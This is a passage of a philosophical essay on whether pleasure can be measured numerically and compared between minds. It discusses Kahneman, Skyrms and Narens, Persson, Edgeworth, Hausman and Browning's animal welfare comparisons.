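Apart from the zero, the original ratings need only be ordinal, because comparing episodes of different lengths tells us the ratios between them. If Ruth judges that eight hours at 5 are as good as one hour at 8, then v(8) must be eight times v(5), which is the ratio between 256 and 32 in the doubling example. The function v is fixed except for its unit, so it is a ratio scale. Kahneman and colleagues also give a condition under which we could skip v and add up the ratings themselves. The condition is that raising two episodes by the same number of points for the same length of time must never change which one ranks higher.

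The theory implies that the order of moments doesn't matter. This is consistent with most people preferring soup before pudding, because eating the pudding first changes how much one enjoys the soup, and the curve already includes that change. Similarly, a brisk walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, so the same walk produces a different curve in each case.

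Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, still finds this part of the theory the most philosophically troubling. A life that starts badly and ends well may be better than one with the same moments in reverse, as some people think, but it doesn't follow that it contains more pleasure.

In practice, people's rankings of episodes don't meet the conditions. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for a minute. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for an extra half-minute while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Colonoscopy patients also gave little weight to time. Their examinations lasted 23 minutes on average and varied a lot,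 but the correlation between an examination's length and how bad the patient later rated it was only 0.03. People seem to remember an episode as roughly the average of its worst moment and its end.

So we can't find v by asking people which past experience they would rather repeat. Someone who ignored duration completely would prefer one hour at 8 to any number of hours at 5, so we would never find the point at which the two balanced. Kahneman and colleagues reply that their conditions describe how people should rank episodes, not how they do, and that people who see a short and a long pain described side by side almost always choose the short one. That is encouraging, but judging whether eight hours of a pleasant concert equal one hour of a wonderful party is much harder than seeing that a pain is better than the same pain plus some more, which takes no arithmetic.

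Daniel Kahneman later lost faith in the project. Mitrouchev quotes a 2018 interview in which Kahneman says he had gradually become convinced that people want to be satisfied with their lives, and care less about how they feel from moment to moment. This is a reason to doubt the importance of what he had tried to measure, but not to doubt that it can be measured.

### Five to four

Another nineteenth-century economist, William Stanley Jevons, wanted to treat pleasure mathematically. In 1871 an anonymous reviewer objected that this would require assigning ratios to our enjoyments, such as five to four for a beefsteak and a glass of beer, and that such a ratio had no particular meaning. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, quote the objection and explain what such a ratio could mean.

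Skyrms and Narens adapt a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised for measuring preferences with gambles. Suppose a man likes steak best, then beer, then dry bread. If he is indifferent between beer for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of steak and a one-third chance of bread, then beer lies two-thirds of the way from bread to steak on his scale of preferences. Skyrms and Narens replace the chances with shares of time. The man now compares an hour of the pleasure of beer with an hour made up of forty minutes of the pleasure of steak and twenty of the pleasure of bread. If he is indifferent, the pleasure of beer lies two-thirds of the way from that of bread to that of steak.

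If every episode lasts an hour, this gives only an interval scale. Bread, beer and steak could be 0, 2 and 3, or 10, 12 and 13. To find the zero, Skyrms and Narens let the episodes vary in length. One episode can follow another, like rods laid end to end, and their values add up. An episode that lasts no time must have no value, which gives episodes a natural zero. An intensity is therefore zero if an hour of it is worth the same as no time at all.

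We can now interpret the reviewer's ratio. The pleasure of steak and the pleasure of beer are in a ratio of five to four if an hour of the first is worth an hour and a quarter of the second.

The method idealizes human psychology, as Skyrms and Narens acknowledge. It assumes that a person can compare any two episodes of pleasure, and that enough of a lesser pleasure always outweighs a greater one. Mill would presumably have denied that any amount of push-pin could outweigh poetry. If he is right about some pair of pleasures, there is no ratio between them.

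Trading time against intensity measures how much a minute at each intensity counts. It measures the intensity itself only if a minute's value is proportional to its intensity. Someone might think that a pain twice as intense is more than twice as bad, so that two hours of the milder pain would be better than one hour of the worse. Their trades would then give a ratio higher than two. Bentham assumed that value is proportional to intensity, but nobody has an independent measure of intensity to check this against.

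### What survives without a shared unit

Skyrms and Narens give each person a ratio scale, but the unit on each scale is arbitrary, so adding up different people's pleasures is meaningless. Suppose option A gives Peter 5 and Paul 2, and option B gives Peter 4 and Paul 3. Both options add up to 7. If we measure Peter's pleasure in units a hundredth of the size, A adds up to 502 and B to 403. A now beats B, even though Peter's pleasure hasn't changed.

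If we multiply the two men's values instead, we get 10 for A and 12 for B. With Peter's new units, we get 1,000 and 1,200. B ranks higher both times because the change of unit multiplies both products by the same number. Skyrms and Narens therefore propose ranking options by the product and work out which familiar utilitarian claims remain meaningful.

| Claim | Meaningful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
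| The value of a person's episode is her intensity added up over time | Yes | A new unit multiplies all her episodes by the same number |
| An experience is pleasant for her, not painful | Yes | The zero isn't arbitrary |
| A long, mild pleasure is worth more to her than a short, intense one | Yes | Both are on her own scale |
| One option has a higher sum, or a higher ordinary average, across several people | No | A new unit for one person can reverse the order |
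| One option has a higher product for a fixed group, all with net pleasure | Yes | A new unit changes both products equally |
| One option is worse for a fixed group, all with net pain, by the product of their pains | Yes | The same |
| A group's pleasure outweighs its pain, when some members are happy and others suffer | No | A new unit for the sufferers can reverse the answer |
| Adding a happy person makes a group better or worse off | No | Her value could be 2 or ½, depending on the unit, so it could double or halve the product |
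| A vast population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives | No | The two populations contain different people |
| Adding people who are almost as happy as the rest lowers the average | No | "Almost as happy" requires a shared unit |
| A "utility monster" gets far more pleasure from resources than anyone else would | No | The same |

The claims about a vast population and a lowered average come from two of Parfit's arguments against forms of utilitarianism, so the theory undermines some of utilitarianism's critics as well as its supporters.

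Multiplying people's pleasures is a strange substitute for adding them. Raising someone from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising someone from 10 to 11 increases it by only a tenth. Multiplying therefore favours people whose pleasures are proportionally easy to increase, which can look kind. With pains, the same arithmetic favours hurting people who are already in a lot of pain, because going from −10 to −11 makes the group's score only a tenth worse.

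Gambles raise another problem. Suppose Adam gets 1, 3 and 5 from options A, B and C, and Eve gets 5, 3 and 1. Multiplying their values for each option gives 5, 9 and 5. A coin toss between A and C leads to a product of 5 either way, but each person's expected value from the toss is 3, and 3 × 3 = 9. A planner must choose whether to multiply before or after taking expected values, and Skyrms and Narens show that either choice violates a plausible principle of rational decision. If she multiplies first, she prefers B to the toss even though Adam and Eve are both indifferent. If she multiplies afterwards, she assigns the toss a value of 9 even though both of its possible outcomes are worth 5.

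Within one mind, "a thousand times as intense" has a clear meaning on this theory, which is that one minute of the greater pleasure is worth a thousand minutes, or nearly seventeen hours, of the lesser. Ruth could hardly judge that directly, but she might get there in three steps, by finding a pleasure worth ten times the mild one, then one worth ten times that, and then one worth ten times that again. To reach the supernova's ratio, she would need forty such steps, and one second of the greatest pleasure would be worth about 3 × 10³² years of the mildest.

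Under the theory, the claim that one mind's pleasure is "a thousand times as intense" as another's has no meaning. We could change the ratio by measuring one mind's pleasures in units a thousandth of the size, without any change in either mind.

Pearce probably can't solve this problem by imagining one person who starts as a human, becomes a posthuman and compares the two. The comparison requires the person's scale to stay the same throughout, and Kahneman and colleagues admit that it probably doesn't stay the same even between infancy and adulthood. Becoming a posthuman would presumably change someone more than growing up did.

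The theory supplies no shared unit, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Narens and Skyrms seem to go further in a later book, *The Pursuit of Happiness*, and hold that any common unit is a convention. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, object that people's bodies and evolutionary history are similar enough that there could be real facts about who feels more.

### Three pinpricks

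The philosopher Ingmar Persson argues in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of “Better/Worse than”* (2014) that pains have no numerical intensity. His argument would apply to pleasures too, so if he is right, even Ruth's private scale is an illusion.

Suppose a person receives three pinpricks, X, Y and Z, with 1, 2 and 3 units of physical force, and their nervous system needs a difference of 2 units to produce any difference in pain. X and Y then hurt equally, and so do Y and Z, but Z hurts more than X. If each pain had a number, X's would equal Y's and Y's would equal Z's, so X's would have to equal Z's, which contradicts the fact that Z hurts more. Persson concludes that the pains can't have numbers.

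If three rods gave such results, we would assume that our measurements had missed a small difference in length. Persson thinks that we can't explain the results for pain this way. A rod's length can explain why it looks longer than another only if it really is longer. But a pain depends on the force of the pin, and the difference in force between X and Z already explains why they feel different, so we don't need hidden differences in the pains themselves. He also thinks that such differences are impossible, because a pain has no features that its subject doesn't feel.

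In the chapter *Why the Intrinsic Value of Hedonic Sensations Is Not Quantifiable*, Persson (2019) contrasts the intensity of a pain with its duration. Ten seconds of pinpricks cause a pain that lasts roughly ten seconds, so the clock that times the pricks can also roughly measure the pain's duration, but the scale that measures the force of the pin can't measure the pain's intensity, even roughly.

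If Persson is right that "equally painful" isn't transitive, "better than" may not be transitive either. Let Y be slightly shorter than X, and Z slightly shorter than Y. Y is better than X because it hurts no more and ends sooner, and Z is better than Y for the same reason. But Z hurts more than X, and this may outweigh its being a little shorter. X would then be better than Z, so the ranking would be circular and Kahneman and colleagues' theorem would no longer apply. Rachels also argues that "hedonically better than" isn't transitive.

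The best reply comes from Larry Temkin, whose book *Rethinking the Good* Persson was discussing. In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) points out that if Y's painfulness depends only on Y, comparing Y with something else can't change it. Y's painfulness could equal X's or Z's, but not both, because those are different. More probably, it lies between them, and each gap is too small to notice.

Persson's own numbers fit this reply. If the three pains have intensities of 1, 2 and 3, and the person can tell two pains apart only when they differ by at least 2, she will make exactly the judgements that were supposed to rule out numbers: X and Y are the same, Y and Z are the same, and X and Z are different.

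Someone can fully feel a toothache and still fail to notice that it is slightly milder than it was a minute ago, because noticing requires remembering the earlier pain and comparing the two, and people can do both badly. Parfit also believed that a pain could become less bad by an amount too small to notice. Persson would answer that a difference in pain that nobody feels isn't a difference in pain, but this confuses feeling a pain with noticing how it compares with another.

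Persson also resists by suggesting that Y could belong to two overlapping kinds of painfulness, one shared with X and one with Z. But if Y has a kind of painfulness that X lacks, the two pains aren't exactly alike. Temkin makes a similar point about outcomes whose values overlap. They are equal in the respect they share, but it would be a mistake to ignore the rest.

The pinpricks therefore don't show that intensity can't be put on a numerical scale, though Temkin's reply doesn't show that it can. One of his own examples is a more serious threat to the method of trading time. He imagines a series of very long lives, each with 15 mosquito bites a month. The first also contains two years of excruciating pain, the next four years of pain that is almost as bad, the next eight years of slightly milder pain, and so on. The last contains no torture, just one extra mosquito bite a month. Most people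 judge each life better than the next, because a slight reduction in pain doesn't make up for its lasting twice as long, yet they also judge the last life better than the first.

No set of numbers can fit all those judgements, since each number would have to be higher than the next and the last higher than the first. Unnoticed differences can't explain the conflict, because the differences between neighbouring lives are easy to notice. Ruth's tenfold steps have the same form. She might accept that each pleasure was worth ten times the one before, and still refuse to give up one minute of the greatest for any amount of the mildest.

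The best defence of the numerical scale is probably that one of the judgements could be wrong. The colonoscopy patients took very little account of how long their examinations had lasted. This is some reason to doubt the comparison between torture and mosquito bites, because we have to imagine an enormous number of bites to make it. But if the judgements are all correct, "a thousand times as intense" may not make sense even within one mind, although "twice as intense" could still make sense for pleasures that are close together in intensity.

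### Finding hedonic zero

Both measurement theories require a real zero. Kahneman and colleagues take it to be a feeling that people can recognize, while Skyrms and Narens take it to be the intensity at which an experience is worth the same as no experience.

Kahneman and colleagues compare hedonic zero to the feeling of being neither hot nor cold. If someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail, she will eventually report that both hands feel neutral. The neutral feeling is the same even though the water temperatures differ. They think we can use this feeling, with some confidence, to match a person's experiences at different times, and even to compare the experiences of different people.

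The pails show that people can recognize a neutral feeling, and that it can arise in different conditions. They are less useful for matching experiences across years, because a person can feel both hands at once but can't feel last year's neutral mood beside today's. Mitrouchev describes a woman who becomes rich, gets used to caviar and no longer enjoys tuna as she did. If she calls tuna "neutral", we can't tell from her rating alone whether she gets less pleasure from it or gets the same pleasure and now uses the word for whatever is ordinary in her new life. A cheerful person may likewise rate her usual mood at the middle of the scale, even though it is well above hedonic zero. Short experiments reduce this problem because people have little time to adapt.

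Mixed feelings are also hard to rate by introspection. Kahneman and colleagues think that pleasure and distress are two attributes whose scales meet at the neutral point. A person can be neutral because she feels neither, as when reading a bus timetable, or because a pleasure and a pain balance, as they might when she eats chocolate while pinching her finger. The two cases feel quite different. Even on Moen's theory, the chocolate and the pinch would be separate experiences on opposite sides of zero, and someone would have to add them up.

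The zero point of a sensation also need not be the zero point of its unpleasantness. In *Smärtans och lidandets intrinsikala dålighet*, a Swedish article on the badness of pain, Persson (2023) suggests that a pain can become so faint that we no longer dislike it. A slight ache in a tired leg might be an example. If so, "no pain at all" on a hospital questionnaire isn't the same as hedonic zero, and a patient who reports a pain of 1 may not be feeling anything bad.

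The alternative is to ask whether a person would choose to end the experience. Suppose Ruth is offered a safe drug that would make her unconscious for the next ten minutes, with no after-effects. Those ten minutes are presumably below zero if she would take it, above zero if she would refuse it, and at zero if she doesn't care either way. This test follows directly from Skyrms and Narens's definition, and it doesn't depend on what Ruth means by "neutral".

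The test works only if the alternative is no experience. Leaving a dull film for the pub shows that the pub is better, but the film could still be mildly pleasant. Ruth must also choose based only on the feeling. She might refuse the drug because she is curious, is sitting with a sick child, or dislikes the idea of being unconscious. She might also refuse because she *wants* the experience to continue even though she doesn't like it, as with the cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose they said was worthless. Counting such choices as signs of pleasure would put hedonic zero in the wrong place.

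Neither test will find the exact zero point. If people can't notice very small differences between feelings, Ruth won't be able to tell experiences slightly above or below zero from neutral ones. But the two tests tend to go wrong for different reasons, so if she calls an experience neutral and also doesn't care whether it is cut short, that is fairly good evidence that it is close to zero.

An approximate zero point may not be good enough. An error of b points in the zero changes the total over T hours by bT, so even a small error adds up in long episodes. Ratios are even more sensitive when one of the feelings is mild. Suppose Ruth's points stand for equal steps, and she rates one pleasure 10 and another 3. If the true zero is at 0, the stronger pleasure is about 3.3 times as intense as the weaker one. If it is at 2, the stronger is 8 times as intense, and if it is at 2.99, about 700 times.

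If intensity can shrink gradually towards zero, any ordinary pleasure is a thousand times as intense as some very faint one, so very large ratios are easy to find. Pearce's prediction is bolder because he compares posthuman bliss with the richest feelings that biology allows today.

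## Can two minds share a unit of pleasure?

Nina and Omar like the same things in the same order. Suppose an all-knowing observer measured their pleasure and found that Nina gets 1 unit from reading the paper, 2 from a hot bath and 4 from a concert, while Omar gets 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. One might expect Omar to behave rather differently from Nina around baths, since he enjoys them a thousand times as much.

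Omar would choose exactly as she does, because he can weigh a bath only against his other pleasures, and those are also a thousand times larger than hers. Both would swap an hour at the concert for two hours in the bath or four with the paper. If they go by expected pleasure, both are indifferent between a certain bath and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the concert and a two-in-three chance of the paper, because 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 for her and 4,000/3 + 2,000/3 = 2,000 for him. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) quotes Jevons as saying in the nineteenth century that one mind could be a thousand times as susceptible as another, and that we would never discover it if the ratio were the same in all directions.

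The argument works for any positive multiplier, and it still works if we add a constant. Let r be Nina's feeling at some moment, and let Omar's feeling in the same situation be a·r + b, where a is positive. Omar then ranks equally long episodes in the same order as Nina, so he makes the same choices between them. We would learn nothing about a or b from those choices, however many we observed.

We can learn something about b if Nina and Omar are able to end an experience. Suppose a = 1 and b = 5, and both are in a lecture so dull that Nina is at −2. Omar is then at +3. If someone offers them the safe drug that brings ten minutes of unconsciousness, Nina takes it and Omar doesn't. In general, Omar prefers an experience to none when a·r + b > 0, or r > −b/a. We can therefore use his choices to find where hedonic zero falls among his feelings, but not to find a. If a were 1,000 and b were 5,000,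 the lecture would put him at +3,000, and he would still refuse the drug.

The woman at the stove, whose feelings run from +40 to +60 after Pearce's adjustment, would turn down the drug at every moment of her life. Once we had ruled out her other reasons for staying awake, we could conclude that she never drops below zero. We could also find that she would trade an hour of her best feeling for an hour and a half of her worst, since 1.5 × 40 = 60. But she would make the same trade if her feelings ran from 0.04 to 0.06, or from 40 billion to 60 billion. So her behaviour could support Pearce's claim that a life can lie wholly above zero, but not his claim that such a life would be billions of times richer than ours.

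Even his more modest suggestion, that the lowest posthuman feelings could lie above the highest human ones, needs more than a shared zero. List distinguishes three kinds of comparison: which side of zero people are on, their levels, and their gains and losses. If Omar is enjoying himself and Nina is in pain, he feels better than she does, whatever units we use. But when both feel pleasure, the units matter. Suppose the human maximum is +10 and the posthuman minimum is +40. If we now measure the posthuman's feelings in units ten times as large, her minimum becomes +4, which is below the human maximum.

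### Robbins's fury

The economist Lionel Robbins made the best-known case against comparing different people's satisfactions in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He was responding to an argument for taking money from the rich, which held that an extra pound means less to someone the more pounds he already has, so moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one must increase total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that a man values extra goods less as he gets more of them, but he denied that we can infer from this how one man's satisfaction compares with another's.

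Robbins argued that we can't test whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. If two economists disagree about which of two goods A prefers, they can ask A, or offer him both and watch. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, since each may claim to get more, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. We also couldn't refute a visitor from another civilisation who said that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought that Western democracies assume equal capacity for satisfaction because the assumption is convenient. He didn't believe it himself, and wrote in a footnote that being told he is no more capable of satisfaction than his neighbour fills him with "unutterable fury".

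It is strange to be furious about that if there is no fact about which of them is more capable. "We can't compare satisfactions" might mean that there is no such fact, or that there is one but nobody can know it. Robbins's examples are all about what we can test, so they support only the second claim. Jevons, too, was describing a real difference that nobody could detect. Others reject both claims and think there is a fact that we can sometimes estimate.

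Bentham seems to have had doubts of the more radical kind. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes him as saying of different people's happiness that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Apples and pears can be added by weight, but it is disputed whether two people's pleasures have any comparable common measure.

List calls a comparison *underdetermined* when all the evidence fits several incompatible answers, and *indeterminate* when there is also no fact about which answer is right. He argues that even indeterminacy wouldn't make comparisons impossible, because we could settle them by a sensible convention, as translators settle on one of several translations that fit everything a speaker does. A convention might be good enough for dividing a budget, but if Omar's thousandfold pleasure, or a posthuman's, were a matter of convention, we could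 get rid of it by choosing a different convention.

Klocksiem (2009), in *On the Measurability of Pleasure and Pain*, argues that pleasures have amounts even if we can't compare them across people. He considers the argument that because accurate comparisons between people are impossible, pleasure isn't measurable at all. He objects that something can be measurable in theory without being measurable in practice. This is surely right. There was a definite number of herring in the North Sea at noon on a given day in 1300, even though nobody will ever know it.

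Klocksiem criticizes philosophers who think we can already compare different people's pleasures. Richard Brandt imagined serving a friend cold soft drinks after one game of tennis and tepid water after another. The friend drinks three times as much of the soft drink, and smiles only when drinking that. Klocksiem replies that people don't always drink more of what they like, since a guest may not be very thirsty on the day he is offered his favourite drink. In any case, he adds, Brandt has compared two enjoyments in the same person. Ilmar Waldner proposed that, other things being equal, someone who chooses quickly has a stronger preference than someone who hesitates. Klocksiem answers that we never know whether other things are equal. His point about Brandt's example is good, but he sets too high a standard in his reply to Waldner, since by that standard we couldn't even know that a child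 screaming with her finger in a door is in pain.

The herring example doesn't prove that there is a fact about Nina and Omar, because herring can obviously be counted and it isn't obvious that pleasures can. A better argument starts from duplicates. Suppose a machine made an exact physical copy of Nina in her bath. Anyone who thinks that feelings depend on the brain should say that the copy enjoys the bath exactly as much as she does. It would be false to say that the copy enjoys it a thousand times as much, whatever units we chose. So there is a fact about how the pleasures of at least one pair of minds compare.

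We could then change the copy one neuron at a time until it became Omar. If pleasantness is a felt dimension, as Moen thinks, there may be a fact at every step about how the two minds' pleasures compare in intensity. If the intensity of a pleasure is only its power to override other motives in the same mind, there may be no such fact once the two minds have different motives. Whether two minds can share a unit therefore depends partly on which theory of pleasure is true.

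### Counting noticeable steps

Edgeworth, who imagined the machine that draws a curve of a person's pleasure, also proposed a unit for it in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). His unit of intensity is the just noticeable difference, the smallest increase in pleasure that someone can detect, and he defines the unit of time in the same way. One unit of intensity for one unit of time is to "count for one", whoever has it. By this measure, if Nina's pleasure in her bath is ten noticeable steps above zero and Omar's in his is twenty, Omar is enjoying his bath twice as much.

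The proposal is attractive partly because any creature that can tell better from worse has noticeable steps, and a patient psychologist might be able to count them. Edgeworth admitted that nobody can prove the steps equal. He compared the assumption that they are equal to the principle in probability theory that events are equally likely if we can't distinguish between them. If Nina can only just notice one improvement and Omar can only just notice another, it is hard to say what would make hers bigger than his.

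But the number of steps depends on a mind's resolution as well as its range. Suppose Nina takes a wine course and learns to distinguish twenty levels of enjoyment where she used to distinguish ten. By Edgeworth's count, her favourite wine now gives her twice the pleasure. Edgeworth could reply that people who notice more enjoy more. Perhaps wine courses do have that effect, but Edgeworth's unit makes it true by definition, and we would want to find out by studying people who had taken a course.

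The steps may also get larger as pleasure increases, just as it takes a brighter lamp to make a visible difference in a bright room. Suppose people notice an increase only when it is at least a tenth of what they already feel. A pleasure a thousand times as intense as another is then about 73 steps above it, because 1.1⁷³ is roughly 1,000. A pleasure 10⁴⁰ times as intense is about 970 steps above. So if Edgeworth counts steps, almost all the difference between the supernova and the glow-worm disappears. For his units to preserve the full ratio, the greater pleasure would have to be at least 10⁴⁰ steps above zero, and the mind feeling it would have to be able to distinguish all those levels.

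Giving every unit the same weight doesn't give every creature the same weight. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, describes an earlier book, from 1877, in which Edgeworth had written a creature's pleasure as

π = k[f(y) − f(β)],

where y is the amount of stimulus it receives, β is the threshold at which pleasure begins, and k is its "capacity for pleasure". The function f rises ever more slowly as y increases. If f is a logarithm, total pleasure is greatest when each creature gets a share in proportion to its k, so a man with a k of 3 should get three times as much as a man with a k of 1. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth compares the problem to dividing fuel among engines, some of which get more energy out of it than others.

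Edgeworth thought k depended on a creature's place in the "order of evolution". He said that under sound utilitarianism, Mr. Pongo, a famous gorilla of the day, was never supposed to count for one. Later in the same book he held that education gives the cultivated man an advantage over the pauper. Baccini argues that by starting with other species, Edgeworth made unequal weights for human beings look like neutral science.

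Edgeworth didn't base any of this on a count of a gorilla's noticeable steps, or a pauper's. He assumed the ranking and took the values of k from it, so Robbins's visitor could have used the same formula for his caste. This shows how easily a formula for comparing pleasures can express prejudices as numbers, though it doesn't make the unit a bad one.

### From 0 to 1

The *zero-one rule* takes the opposite approach and gives every mind the same range. It scores each mind's worst state 0 and its best state 1, and places the other states proportionally between them. Nina's best moment and Omar's now count equally, and the factor of a thousand disappears. The rule would do the same for any two minds, so anyone who adopts it assumes from the start that all minds have the same range of intensity.

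Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that philosophers and economists must accept this if they hold that a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers, whatever she feels about it. He imagines that Ira and Jill are each at the bottom of their own rankings. Neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can have less preference satisfaction than the other. The same reasoning applies at the top. If their preferences also have numerical strengths, with an upper and a lower limit, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare the states in between.

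Hausman thinks the rule's results are so implausible that we should give up the idea that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. For example, people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off because their actual lives fall further short of the best they can conceive. Weintraub (1996), in a reply with the same title, says that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail. She adds that if we must reject every theory of welfare that doesn't allow acceptable comparisons between people, we may lose other plausible theories too. Hedonism could well be one of them.

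His argument doesn't apply to pleasure in any case. Two people can't be at the top of their rankings to different degrees, but the best feeling Jill can have might be more intense than the best Ira can have. To apply the rule to pleasure, we have to assume that their hedonic ranges are equally wide, which may be a fair guess for Ira and Jill. In an EA Forum discussion of Hausman's article, one commenter objected that the rule would make it as good to take a bacterium from its worst state to its best as to do the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally. That reply answers the objection about bacteria if they have no such preferences, but it doesn't help with an animal that has very faint feelings.

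The rule also does not show where hedonic zero falls. It gives 0 to both a man with a kidney stone and the woman at the stove in her worst moment, although he would beg for an anaesthetic and she would refuse one. Heather Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, mentions a version that sets the best state at 1, the neutral state at 0 and the worst at −1.

This can conflict with people's own choices. A participant in the same EA Forum discussion wondered about people who would accept different odds of their best and worst possible experiences. One person might be indifferent between feeling nothing and a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of the best and a 49 per cent chance of the worst, while another needs odds of 80 to 20. The worst experience is then about as bad as the best is good for the first person, but four times as bad for the second, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2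 × 4.

We can't set both extremes at 1 and −1 for both people. If we set their best states at 1, their worst states are about −1.04 and −4. If we set their worst states at −1, their best states are about 0.96 and 0.25, so the first person's greatest pleasure is nearly four times the second's. The rule gives us no reason to prefer either scale. Gerasimou (2019) also notes in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* that choices between gambles reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as the strength of their preferences. We could avoid that problem by asking how many hours of the best state would make up for an hour of the worst, but we would still have to decide which extreme to hold equal.

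### Putting oneself in the other's place

Parents who decide that the fair will mean more to their six-year-old than to their teenager probably imagine being each child in turn, rather than counting steps or normalising anything. The economist John Harsanyi thought people could compare welfare in roughly this way, by imagining themselves in each person's position, with that person's tastes, and judging which position is better.

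Browning doubts that our judgements would match the facts. It is hard to set aside our own desires even when we imagine being another human, and probably impossible when we imagine being a lungfish. If two people imagine being the lungfish and disagree, they have no other way to settle the disagreement. Hausman makes a related objection to comparing preferences this way. We know roughly how people's circumstances shape what they want, but we have no laws that would let us measure the satisfaction of different people's wants on a common scale.

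When the woman with the crab sandwich tries to imagine how much the octopus is enjoying its crab, she has only her own feelings to work with, so she has to assume how the octopus's feelings compare with hers. If she pictures its delight as the greatest she has ever known, she has in effect applied the zero-one rule. If she pictures a faint version of her own pleasure, she has assumed that the octopus feels less intensely than she does.

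Harsanyi's answer for comparisons between people, as List quotes him, is that if two people behave alike in every relevant way we can observe, a hidden difference between them is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". On this view, we can use imagination to compare people's pleasures because people are alike, and good scientists don't believe in a difference like Jevons's thousandfold one without a reason. Donald Davidson describes a sceptical reply that without evidence, science has no reason to suppose either a difference or sameness.

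The measurement of time gives some support to Harsanyi. We can't put yesterday's second beside today's to compare them. Klocksiem reports John Hall's observation that our standard for time is a recurring series of events, which we take to be equally long because of a physical hypothesis. If we are willing to assume that the same process takes the same time on Tuesday as on Monday, it seems reasonable to assume that the same process feels the same in Omar as in Nina. But Harsanyi's principle covers only creatures that are alike in the relevant ways, so we can't apply it to an octopus, which is unlike us in nearly all of those ways.

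### Two otters

Browning imagines giving yabbies (Australian crayfish) to Paddy and Sneezy, two otters she once worked with, and combining the changes in their calls and heart rates into a single score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy scores 100. Paddy may be enjoying her yabbies more, or Sneezy may be enjoying his just as much but showing it less. Browning concludes that comparisons of welfare are underdetermined, because a difference in the scores could come from a difference in feeling, a difference in how feeling shows, or both. She is willing to assume that neither otter hates yabbies while appearing to enjoy them, since an animal that sought out what it hated would not survive long.

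To compare the otters' pleasure, we have to hold one of the two sources of difference fixed. We could assume that the otters have a *similar capacity* for feeling. In Browning's example, Paddy's scores range from 15 in the worst conditions to 350 in the best, and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. Paddy's score of 200 is (200 − 15)/(350 − 15), or about 0.55, of the way up her range, and Sneezy's score of 100 is (100 − 2)/(180 − 2), also about 0.55, of the way up his. This applies the zero-one rule again, and it implies that they like the yabbies equally. If we instead assume a *similar response*, so that the same score means the same feeling in either otter, Paddy likes them twice as much as Sneezy does. We can't choose between these assumptions by measuring the same scores more precisely.

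Browning thinks that other evidence can sometimes support the assumptions that two animals have a similar capacity for feeling and show their feelings in similar ways. A similar capacity is more plausible when the animals have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, and the structures that generate feelings appear to have a common origin in all mammals. Similar ways of showing feelings are more plausible when the same bodily pathways lead from the feeling to its outward signs. If two animals have matching scores across a wide range of conditions, we can make both assumptions together, because otherwise their feelings would have to differ and their ways of showing them would have to differ by exactly the amount needed to hide it.

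This is a partial answer to Jevons. Choices reveal only how a creature's feelings compare with one another, but a pulse or a smile isn't a comparison between feelings. List points out that if we multiply one person's feelings by ten and leave her outward signs alone, we must suppose that she converts feeling into signs at a tenth of the usual rate. For Omar, the rate would have to be a thousandth of the usual one. Presumably something in his nervous system would have to explain that, and if anatomists found that his nerves worked just like Nina's, the thousandfold difference would be much harder to believe. So with two similar humans, and perhaps two otters, we can do better than saying there is a fact nobody can know.

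The evidence weakens quickly as animals become less alike. Mice urinate in a new place to mark it with their scent, while rats do so because they are afraid. Tethering lowers the level of certain stress hormones in bulls and raises it in pigs. Prey animals tend to keep quiet when they are in pain, to hide their weakness from predators. Browning therefore trusts signs such as heart rate more, because they seem to vary less between individuals than behaviour does. She also suggests looking at many signs at once. If Paddy reacts more strongly than Sneezy on all of them, Paddy probably feels more. Browning acknowledges that this works only if the signs have separate causes. If a single signal from the brain drives both an animal's calls and its heart rate, Paddy may just have a stronger signal without feeling more.

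Browning's hardest case is a zoo manager who can afford either new logs for a tank of ten lungfish or a heated rock for a lion. The two species share few signs of pleasure, and their capacities for it may be entirely different. The manager could count their neurons, but that would assume that neuron count relates to capacity for feeling in the same way in both species, which is another form of the similar-response assumption. Browning says we shouldn't make direct comparisons when neither assumption has good support.

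She suggests that the manager decide on some other basis. He might treat a lungfish's best life as being as important as a lion's, even if the lion's is three times as intense, though a utilitarian would then think he had given the lion too little weight. He might follow the rule that nobody should end up worse off, but the logs and the rock both satisfy it. Browning adds that a comparison need only be good enough for the decision at hand, and in this case a rough one is enough. If the logs or the rock would raise each animal's pleasure by a tenth of its own range for equally long, the manager should buy the logs unless the lion's range is more than ten times as wide as a lungfish's.

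## How much do human beings differ in how intensely they feel?

A person can tell us how much she is enjoying herself, but her words may not mean what ours would. Linda Bartoshuk, an American psychologist who studies taste, has worked on this problem for decades. *Measuring Magnitude*, the Association for Psychological Science's report of one of her lectures, gives the example of a woman who calls the pain of childbirth "very strong" and later that day says the same of a cup of tea. She means that the tea was very strong for tea, not that it was as intense as the labour.

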